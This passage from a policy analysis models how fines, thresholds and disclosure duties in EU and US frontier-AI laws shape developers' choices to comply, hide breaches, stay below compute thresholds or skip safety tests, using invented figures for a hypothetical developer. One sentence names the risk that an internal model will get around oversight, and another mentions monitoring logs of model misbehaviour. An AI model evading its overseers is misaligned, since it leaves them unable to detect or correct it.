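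If Fennimore's costs are in euros and its annual turnover is €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. Hiding would carry a 10% chance of that fine, an expected cost of €60 million, so Fennimore would choose to comply for €40 million. A company of the same size that lacks the staff to comply would hide if the Commission used the whole ceiling, because its expected cost for a deficient report would be 15 + 300 = €315 million. To keep that company from hiding, the Commission would have to fine deficient reports less than €90 million, or 15% of the ceiling.

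The Commission can do this, since Article 101 sets only a maximum. But until the Commission has decided some cases, at least, a company choosing whether to take part has to guess how it will grade its fines. For a smaller company, the maximum itself is too low. With a turnover of €2 billion, the most a company can be fined is €60 million. A 10% chance of that fine has an expected cost of only €6 million, which is low enough that even Fennimore would hide.

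### Admitting a breach or covering it up

The scales also affect a developer that has already broken a rule and must decide whether to own up. If it admits the breach, it pays the fine for the breach, B. If it covers the breach up, it pays nothing unless the authority finds out, in which case it pays B plus a further fine, L, for the silence or the lie. On fines alone, covering up is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below

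B / (B + L)

A well-designed scale makes this break-even chance low. In California, suppose an incident shows that a developer ignored its own framework, and each violation draws the full $1 million fine. Reporting the incident costs the developer $1 million, while staying silent costs $2 million if the state finds out, so silence is cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. In New York and Illinois, failing to report might count as a later violation, with a $3 million cap. The break-even chance would then fall to 25%, so in this case the tripled cap helps encourage reporting.

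Daily fines give developers a much stronger reason to report. Suppose a developer breaches its framework for ten days, then reports the incident and corrects the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe at most $10 million. If it stays silent for 300 days while the breach continues, it could owe almost $600 million for the breach and the silence. Silence therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.7%. The bill offers no reduction to developers that report themselves, but stopping the daily fine early works somewhat like one.

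The weakest incentive to be honest is in Article 99 of the EU Act, which covers AI systems more broadly. A guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, written before the 2026 amendments, lists three tiers of fines: up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, up to 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and up to 1% or €7.5 million for supplying incorrect or misleading information. For a large company with a breach in the 3% tier, honesty costs less than lying only if the chance of discovery is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. For a prohibited practice, the threshold is 87.5%. The fine for lying stays at 1%, so the worse the breach, the more likely discovery must be before honesty costs less.

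Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for lying than for other breaches. If the Commission can fine a provider separately for the breach and for the misleading answer, the provider breaks even by lying when its chance of being caught is 50%. If one ceiling covers both and the breach alone would reach it, lying does not increase the fine, so the provider gains by lying whenever it has any chance of not being caught.

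### Orders to stop a dangerous model

None of the US measures fines a developer simply for building a dangerous model. The state laws punish a developer for departing from its framework or hiding an incident, and leave the harm to other areas of law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, and would penalize violations of those orders. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A violation could bring a civil fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful one could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

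This puts the heaviest penalty on the most dangerous conduct, as Stigler recommended. But an order has to name the developer and the model, so the Secretary can't issue one against a model the government doesn't know about. The fine for defying an order, however large, doesn't make hiding a model more expensive until someone discovers it.

The suspension also makes reporting a breach more expensive. Suppose the developer that could report its breach after ten days and pay $10 million is a very large developer that earns half its revenue from the model in question. At the minimum revenue for its tier, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $103 million in sales. If the developer would be suspended whether it reported the breach or was found out later, the break-even chance of discovery rises from 1.7% to about 16%, which makes silence look attractive to many more companies even though the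 fines are the same.

The bill softens this by requiring the Secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The Secretary must also lift an order once the model no longer poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that has a fix ready when it reports may therefore lose little or nothing to a suspension, but one that can't fix the danger it has found has the strongest financial reason not to report it.

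### More eyes on the companies that take part

Several provisions of the FRONTIER Act would make violations easier to prove, but mostly against developers that already take part in oversight. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could then sue over violations. Auditors would have to describe any material departure from a developer's framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit. The licensed verifiers that examine very large developers could refer violations to federal and state prosecutors, and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

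All of this raises q, the chance of a fine for flawed participation, far more than it raises p, the chance of catching a hidden developer. In the earlier example with daily fines, the expected cost was $65 million for a deficient report and $90 million for hiding. If better scrutiny raises q from 50% to 80% and p stays at 10%, the expected cost of a deficient report rises to $15 million + $80 million = $95 million. A company that can't comply in full would then hide, even though the fines haven't changed.

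Scrutiny can also encourage companies to take part, because an auditor may find a flaw early and recommend a correction before many days of fines have built up. If scrutiny cuts the life of the flaw from 100 days to 50, the fine is $50 million and the deficient report costs 15 + 40 = $55 million, less than before. Whether audits attract or deter companies may depend on how quickly the auditor works and whether prosecutors pursue flaws that a company has already corrected.

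The bill's fine for very large developers applies to a list of subsections that omits the duties to keep verifiers' assessments for five years and to show officials the unredacted versions. The list does include a subsection about state attorneys general that places no duty on developers, so the omission may be a drafting slip. As written, a developer that destroyed those assessments might face a court injunction but no daily fine under that clause.

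### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois can't have enforced their laws yet, because the laws start to apply in January 2027. The best-documented dispute so far concerns California's SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, accused OpenAI of breaking that law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

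In May OpenAI had published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, which determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, it did not assign tiers to any of them.

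OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. The company called this policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices line up with legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. That gap makes OpenAI's defense weaker for loss of control than for cyber risk, where it published a rating under another name.

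If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million. Counting each missing tier would make twelve violations and raise the maximum to $12 million. SB 53's penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), doesn't specify how to count violations. Only the state Attorney General can bring the case, so a watchdog's accusation can damage a company's reputation but can't by itself lead to a fine.

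The Midas Project built its case by comparing OpenAI's published framework with the safety documents that accompanied each model. A vaguer framework would have given the group much less to compare. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Under SB 53, a developer can therefore lawfully reduce its exposure to fines by promising less, as long as its framework still covers the required topics.

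The other US measures limit this loophole to different degrees. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Under both, developers still have an incentive to promise only the minimum.

According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, California's emergency services office must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states will combine and anonymize the incidents, so a developer won't learn from the reports which company disclosed what, or whether a particular disclosure led to a fine.

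## Staying below thresholds and out of approval systems

Fines can influence only developers that the law covers, so a developer can avoid even a large fine for hiding by arranging its business to stay outside the law's scope.

Suppose Fennimore's planned model needs 1.05 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold of 10^26. Trimming the run by 5% would bring it below the threshold but make the model slightly worse, costing the company $12 million in sales. Compliance costs $40 million, and hiding has an expected cost of $30 million when the fine is $300 million. Trimming is cheapest, and stays cheapest if the legislature raises the fine to $3 billion. A competitor planning a run of 10^27 operations would have to cut its computation by 90%, which would probably ruin the product. Lawful avoidance is therefore tempting mainly for companies near a threshold.

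When a developer builds a smaller model to stay below a threshold, the harm depends on how well the threshold separates dangerous models from safer ones. The regulator loses little if the smaller model really is safer, but if it isn't, a dangerous model goes without oversight even though nobody has broken a rule.

### Counting the computation

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and the US laws set theirs at 10^26, but in both places developers count their own operations. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a provider should estimate the total before a large run and notify the European Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, gives the provider at most two weeks to do so after it meets the threshold or learns that it will.

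Counting training computation requires judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a legislature would have to settle, including whether the total covers computation used to generate artificial training data, and whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The definition doesn't mention artificial training data, so a developer slightly over the threshold could leave that computation out and have an arguable case.

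Training computation has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its o1 model, which reasons through a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics. Yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Such models do better when they get more computation while answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation, so a developer can train a model below the threshold and recover some of the lost ability when the model is used.

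California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold, as Kodama and Chen explain, so a company remains covered even if its next model is smaller. But the duty to report incidents concerns the developer's frontier models, so a small, capable model can fall outside that duty even when its developer is covered by the law.

### Revenue and spending

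SB 53's $500 million revenue test is based only on the previous calendar year. A young company whose first successful model raises its revenue above that figure keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

Companies would find it harder to avoid the FRONTIER Act's test by timing their spending. The test covers the previous 36 months, is recalculated every month and includes the company's affiliates. To count as a large developer, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue over that period as well as the $1 billion in AI spending, however its accountants classify the spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Their clause would never cover a company that spends a steady $900 million a year, but that company would exceed the bill's spending threshold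 in its second year.

The bill also has gaps. Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could spend $10 billion without becoming a large developer. The bill also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits a subsidiary that the developer controls directly. That is probably a drafting error, but a company's lawyers could exploit it.

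### Keeping a model off the market

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that this rule remains in force. A developer can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe, but it then gives up its European revenue.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it plans to sell the model, but a model it keeps for its own research may stay outside the Act.

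US measures cover more of what developers do internally. SB 53 already requires summaries of internal risk, and the FRONTIER Act would also make large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. Neither rule lets outsiders see internal models, so a developer can still leave an incident involving one unreported.

### Judging one's own system not high-risk

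The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, meaning applications built with AI rather than the underlying models. These include safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Under Article 6(3), a provider whose system has a listed use can avoid the main requirements by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database.

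The Commission tried to remove the registration duty through the digital omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reported that the attempt failed. In their recitals, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance", but they did shorten the form. The published text deletes the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where the system is available, so officials now have less information when they check the database for doubtful claims. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, and national authorities can request the full assessment.

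The omnibus also changed which systems the rules cover. Systems used solely for convenience, automation or quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A provider can therefore avoid the rules by releasing a system before they start and not changing its design significantly.

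The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep providers from avoiding high-risk classification through wording alone. If a company markets a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing encouraged them. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts.

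The European Commission's *Article 80* page describes how a national authority can challenge a provider's judgment that its system is not high-risk. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt that judgment evaluates the system. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider faces a fine if it misses it. A provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces a fine even if it complies after the authority finds out.

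An honest mistake therefore costs little more than late compliance, and a deliberate one can look much the same from outside. Suppose compliance costs a provider €4 million. The authority evaluates one misclassified system in ten and can prove intent in a third of those cases. If the fine is €15 million, misclassification has an expected cost of

(0.1 × 4) + (0.1 × 1/3 × 15) = €0.9 million

The fine would have to exceed €108 million for honesty to be cheaper. If the Act's 3% ceiling applies, only a company with turnover above €3.6 billion could owe that much. If the authority could prove intent every time, a fine above €36 million would be enough. The written assessment therefore matters, because thin or backdated reasoning in it is evidence of intent.

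The omnibus makes the EU's AI Office the only enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists. It will therefore oversee most of the largest developers' self-assessments, with stronger powers than one would expect from the registration form.

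### What a penalty can reach

At each boundary, a company can change what it does or misrepresent what it does. Penalties can reach only the misrepresentation.

| Boundary | Lawful way to stay outside | Conduct that a penalty can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Train a smaller model | Understating the total or hiding part of the run |
| Revenue or spending | Earn or spend less | Concealing an affiliate's accounts |
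| EU market | Sell elsewhere | Selling in the EU without notifying the Commission |
| Research exclusion in the EU | Keep the model for research before release | Passing off a model already on the market as research |
| High-risk classification | Redesign the system, or release it before the rules apply | Misclassifying it to escape the rules |

Splitting a company in two falls between these columns, because each half may report its spending truthfully even though the same people control both. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other fields of law already deal with this. Courts can disregard a sham company, labor law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking regulators test for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such maneuvers to be particularly obvious because only five to ten US firms build the most advanced models.

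To discourage companies from lawfully avoiding oversight, a legislature has to change what the rules cover or make compliance cheaper. Fennimore gives up $12 million by trimming its model, so it would train the larger one and comply if compliance cost $10 million. Treating participants harshly encourages avoidance instead. Suppose a company would lose $45 million by trimming its model and could comply for $40 million. If officials wrongly fine one sound report in ten, at $100 million each, the expected cost of compliance rises to $50 million and the company trims its model.

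### Applying for approval

In an approval system, a developer decides whether to apply and cannot release a product until an authority approves it. None of the frontier-AI measures discussed so far requires government approval before a model is released. The nearest equivalent in the EU is an outside assessment before sale. Among the Annex III uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems. The omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of these assessments for the systems it supervises, and the provider pays for them.

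*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models approval as a game between a firm and a regulator, with drug approval as the leading example. The firm knows more about its product than the regulator. It can submit the product, test it further or abandon it, and the regulator can rule only on what the firm submits. The regulator's errors therefore depend partly on firms' choices, because it can't approve a drug, good or bad, that the maker never submits.

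A simpler calculation shows when a penalty for a failed application helps. Let V be the value of approval, K the cost of applying, s the chance of success, and R the loss from a refusal, including any fine. A firm applies if

sV > K + (1 − s)R

or, rearranged, if s is greater than (K + R) / (V + R).

Suppose approval is worth $100 million and applying costs $20 million. The regulator approves 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones, and developers know which kind they have. With no penalty, any developer with more than a 20% chance of approval applies, so developers of both kinds apply. A $20 million penalty for being refused raises the break-even chance to 33%. As intended, only developers of good models then apply.

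If the regulator's tests are poor, and it approves 60% of good models and 50% of bad ones, a $20 million penalty no longer deters developers of bad models. Only a penalty between $60 million and $100 million deters them without also deterring developers of good models, and even that works only if every model is worth the same. With a $70 million penalty, the developer of a good model that is worth $40 million because its market is small needs an 82% chance of approval, so it doesn't apply. The developer of a bad model worth $200 million needs only a 33% chance, so it does apply.

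A penalty for being refused approval can also affect when a developer applies. If further testing and repair before applying would raise the chance of approval from 60% to 80%, the work is worth 0.2 × (V + R), where V is the value of approval and R is the penalty. If V is $100 million, the work is worth $20 million without a penalty and $30 million with a penalty of $50 million. If it costs $25 million, the developer does it only when there is a penalty.

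All this assumes that a developer with a bad product gains nothing by not applying for approval. That is roughly true of a drug company, which can't do much with a drug it isn't allowed to sell. But an AI developer can use an unapproved model for its own coding and research, unless the approval rule also covers internal use. If penalties deter that developer from applying, the regulator loses the information in the application, and much of the danger remains.

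Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether approval regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government license that depends on the results. They thought it would fit poorly in several respects, since the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a model. Because the harms are so uncertain, the case with poor tests is the more realistic one for now. The difficulty of defining the product also lets a developer avoid applying by describing a major upgrade as a change to an approved model. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these difficulties.

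### Evidence from firms at other thresholds

The best-known measurements of threshold avoidance come from labor law. French firms take on many legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms bunched just below 50 employees, and that there were fewer just above than a standard model predicts. In that model, abler managers run larger firms, and the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases.

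They estimated from the size of this distortion that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor, and that the economy lost 3.4% of GDP when wages can't fully adjust and 1.3% when they can. So a fairly modest burden on each firm was enough to change the size firms chose to be. Counts of firms by reported size can't by themselves show whether a firm stopped hiring or misreported its staff, though the law would treat the two very differently.

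Bunching by AI developers appears to be only a prediction so far. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, but offer no data on whether any has. They also note that outsiders didn't know whether OpenAI's o-series models had crossed 10^26 operations. A study like the French one needs thousands of firms with known sizes, and AI has perhaps ten leading developers, which seldom publish their training compute. One model at 0.98 × 10^26 operations wouldn't prove that its developer was avoiding the threshold. A planning memo showing that the developer chose the figure because of the law would be better evidence, but only an investigator or a whistleblower is likely to obtain one.

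The French result may also overstate the danger for AI. A firm with 49 employees can often manage without hiring a fiftieth, but a leading developer that held its models at a fixed size would fall behind its competitors. Companies just behind the leaders seem more likely to stay below a threshold, as do makers of small models that perform well for their size.

### Making coverage harder to escape

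Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly propose attaching duties to the company instead of the model. A company that spends enough on AI would have to regularly disclose major new abilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying. It couldn't avoid these duties by scaling back one model, and nobody would have to decide whether an upgrade counts as a new model. They concede that the approach could cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, since it would exclude small companies that have such models.

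The FRONTIER Act only partly adopts this idea. Its size tests apply to companies, but it covers only those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $3 billion on several models of 0.9 × 10^26 operations each would not be covered.

Another remedy is to let regulators update the threshold. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the European Commission has a duty to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise the thresholds, which would reduce coverage. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. A change would also take at least 180 days to come into force, giving developers time to plan around it.

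When rules cover a model automatically, the developer has to show why they shouldn't apply. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this with evidence about the model, as Steptoe explains, but the duties continue if the Commission rejects its arguments. A provider that doesn't notify the Commission is in breach and can be fined. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, so keeping a model under the threshold is a less reliable way to avoid the duties, provided the Commission knows enough about the model to act.

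A legislature could avoid proxies and cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate their own models, because a company that never looked for the ability would have no finding that put it under the law.

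## Choosing not to test

A developer that can't avoid being covered by the rules can still avoid discovering problems by not testing for them. If reporting a bad result would hurt the company, the duty to report it gives the company a reason not to run the test.

Suppose Fennimore is deciding whether to run one more test on a model it has already registered. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The test costs 2 and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard. If the hazard exists and Fennimore skips the test, the company loses 20 on average to lawsuits and emergency repairs. If Fennimore finds the hazard, fixing it quietly costs 5. Disclosing and fixing it costs 60, because the release slips, customers hesitate and officials start asking about the company's other models.

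| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Test, disclose and fix | 2 + (0.2 × 60) | 14 |
| Test and fix quietly | 2 + (0.2 × 5) | 3 |

With no duty to disclose, Fennimore tests its product and quietly fixes any hazard it finds, because that costs 3. A disclosure duty that Fennimore can't evade raises the cost of testing to 14, so it chooses not to test, at a cost of 4. The regulator learns nothing in either case, but under the duty any hazard also stays in the product.

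An expected penalty above 10 for skipping the test would make Fennimore test and disclose. If the authority catches one skipped test in ten, the fine has to exceed 100. More generally, let k be the cost of the test, h the chance that it finds a hazard, D the cost of disclosing and fixing the hazard, and U the cost of leaving it untested. The expected penalty for skipping, S, restores testing if

S > k + h(D − U)

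With Fennimore's figures, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10. Instead of imposing a penalty, the government could make disclosure cheaper, since Fennimore would choose to test if D fell below 10.

The penalty needed to persuade a developer to test is larger if the developer thinks a hazard is more likely. A developer that puts the chance of a hazard at 5% needs an expected penalty above 4, and one that puts it at 50% needs more than 22. A uniform expected penalty of 10 would therefore persuade the first developer to test but not the second, which has more reason to worry.

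Fennimore could also test and illegally conceal any hazard it finds. If X is the expected penalty for concealing a hazard, this plan costs 3 + 0.2X. Once X passes 5, the plan costs more than not testing, so Fennimore stops testing. A company that has already found a hazard would prefer to disclose it only once X passes 55. Raising X alone never leads Fennimore to disclose anything, because the company can always choose not to test. A legislature that wants disclosures needs both a penalty above 10 for skipping the test and a penalty above 55 for concealing a hazard.

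### The value of being able to keep quiet

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out the general argument for consumer products. In their model, each firm sells a product that may harm its buyers. The firm doesn't know how much harm to expect but can pay to find out, which costs some firms more than others. Buyers know how harmful such products are on average, but they can't see how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has measured it. They pay less for a product they think is more dangerous.

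If the law requires firms to disclose test results, buyers infer that a silent firm hasn't tested and assume its product is average. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Silence then makes buyers somewhat suspicious, but a firm hiding a bad result still benefits because buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested.

A small example shows the size of the effect. When demand is a straight line, Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives a firm's profit, in suitable units, as (10 − h)² / 4, where h is now the harm that buyers expect. Suppose the true harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and half the firms test when disclosure is voluntary. The average harm among silent firms is then 4.67.

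| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 16 | 16 |
| Profit after a bad result | 4 | 7.1 |
| Profit without testing | 9 | 7.1 |
| Average profit with testing, before its cost | 10 | 11.6 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 1 | 4.4 |

In this model, a firm whose test costs 3 will run it if disclosure is voluntary and skip it if disclosure is mandatory. The test is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can hide a bad result and because buyers' suspicion lowers the profit of a firm that doesn't test. Under mandatory disclosure, the test still has some value because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price, so a firm will still test if the test costs little enough.

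Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more and publish more good news. But voluntary disclosure never leads firms to publish bad news, which is what an AI regulator most needs to hear. Their model is therefore more useful for explaining why a duty to disclose discourages testing than for arguing that disclosure should stay voluntary for AI.

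The model also leaves out repairs, because each firm chooses how carefully to make its product before it learns how harmful the product is. Fennimore can fix the flaws it finds, so its private testing still makes the product safer. But other developers whose AI models have the same flaws get no warning.

### What the result depends on

The result requires that some firms don't know their own risk. In an earlier version of the work, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) contrast their model with those of Grossman and Milgrom, who assumed in 1981 that firms already had the information. In Grossman's model, no group of firms can stay silent for long, because the safest would disclose its risk so that buyers stopped treating it as average, then the next safest would do the same, and so on. Economists call this *unraveling*, and where it happens, a disclosure duty is hardly needed.

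A firm also has to be unable to prove that it hasn't tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify this, but that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has test results. They admit that the two assumptions are in some tension, and reply that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the state could never find out, firms would hide bad results with or without a duty to disclose them.

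Two further assumptions probably make the model too optimistic about AI. It first assumes that firms have no advance suspicions about their own products, whereas an AI developer often has hints from earlier AI models. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms did have suspicions, buyers would read a decision not to test as a bad sign. The model also assumes that each firm makes a different product, so its results reveal nothing about anyone else's. According to the 2006 version, if all firms made the same product, they would all benefit from one firm's research and few would pay for it. Frontier models are similar enough that when a developer publishes its findings about a new hazard, its competitors may benefit from that research too.

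Finally, the model assumes that the state doesn't regulate testing. Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could do so perfectly, it should require disclosure too, since a duty to disclose could no longer discourage anyone from testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing perfectly, partly because regulators can't see what testing would cost each firm.

### Who pays for the harm

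Liability for harm changes the result in some cases, but not under *negligence*, where a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every firm takes the required care and so never pays. Buyers bear the remaining harm, and they still want to know how large it is. Disclosure duties therefore discourage testing just as they do without liability.

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, no matter how careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so news about the risk doesn't affect what they will pay. Because a firm loses no sales by publishing a bad result, the disclosure duty no longer affects its decision to test. It still has a reason to test, since knowing how much compensation it is likely to owe helps it set its price.

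This result depends on full compensation. A developer whose model helped to cause a disaster might owe more than it could pay, and many of the victims would be bystanders rather than customers. Strict liability also wouldn't stop an official from suspending the model after reading the report. In Fennimore's case, strict liability would help only by raising the cost of an untested hazard. If Fennimore expected to pay more than 70 for such a hazard, instead of 20, it would test and disclose without a penalty.

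### Monitoring that produces evidence

Monitoring employees can have the same drawback as testing. US law can hold a corporation criminally liable for crimes its employees commit at work. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that closer monitoring prevents some crimes but makes the remaining ones easier to prove. If the second effect is larger, monitoring raises the company's expected penalty.

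Suppose a company's employees commit ten offenses a year, the government discovers 10% of them, and each discovery costs the company $10 million. Its expected penalty is $10 million a year. A monitoring program cuts the offenses to six, but it creates records and witnesses, so the government now discovers 40% of them. The expected penalty rises to $24 million. If the legislature doubles the fine, the expected penalty is $20 million without monitoring and $48 million with it, so monitoring adds $28 million instead of $14 million.

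Later scholars have made similar arguments. Coffee (2022) describes critics who argue that harsh corporate penalties reduce monitoring, in part because they make discovering and reporting a crime far more costly. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to destroy a firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, may discourage professional firms from looking for misconduct.

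Lawmakers can respond by reducing penalties for companies that monitor. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) observed that lawmakers were replacing strict liability for employees' conduct with rules that reduce or remove liability for companies that act to deter wrongdoing. In the example, a discount of more than 58% on each fine would bring the expected penalty with monitoring below $10 million. A smaller discount would reward the company for monitoring, but the company would still be better off not monitoring.

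An AI developer's models are in some ways like those employees. Recording everything a model does inside the company helps the developer stop misbehavior, but the logs also show what went wrong and when the developer could have known.

### What California leaves to the developer

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. California's SB 53 leaves more of this to the developer.

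The weakest point is the duty to summarize internal-use risks for the state's emergency services office, Cal OES, because it covers only the assessments that a developer chooses to make. In its recommendations for amending SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by making its assessments less thorough. Penalties for concealment would not apply, because the developer would have hidden nothing.

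In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the same institute, Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the same point about any law that ties reporting to a risk assessment but sets no minimum for that assessment. They add that companies who volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

A developer's binding safety framework could fill the gap, but only if it commits the developer to the missing assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. It extends them to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model will get around oversight. Under that wording, OpenAI could apparently skip a biology test on a purely internal model without breaking its commitment. OpenAI may well do more in practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in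 November 2026, includes alignment tests and close monitoring among the measures for internal use.

If a developer promises a test but doesn't run it, the state may not notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These work better at exposing a hidden result than a skipped test, because a skipped test produces no alarming document to leak.

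SB 53's fines are also too low to change Fennimore's decision, which would take an expected penalty of more than $10 million. The law caps the fine at $1 million, so the expected penalty would be only $1 million even if detection were certain. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, with a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would pass $10 million after the test was 100 days overdue, provided the company had a duty to run it.

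SB 53 reduces the cost of disclosing. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to Cal OES confidential. If confidentiality cut Fennimore's cost of disclosure from 60 to 30, testing with disclosure would cost 8 instead of 14, and an expected penalty above 4 would be enough.

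### Requiring developers to look

LawAI proposes that SB 53 require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, explicitly to discourage willful blindness. LawAI would pair this duty with a broader definition of a reportable incident, because the current one is narrow. A developer without such procedures would then be in breach even if no incident had occurred.

The institute would also replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports. Large developers would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk, as well as the risks from using AI to automate AI research. If a risk rose well above the level last reported, they would have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours.

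Regular reports make a missing test easier to notice. If the form has a section on biological risk, Fennimore must give a result, admit that it hasn't tested, or lie. If it admits that it hasn't tested, the authority doesn't have to discover the omission, so a fine just above 10 deters as well as a fine above 100 would otherwise. If it lies, it risks the penalty for false statements, and an investigator can check the claim against its records.

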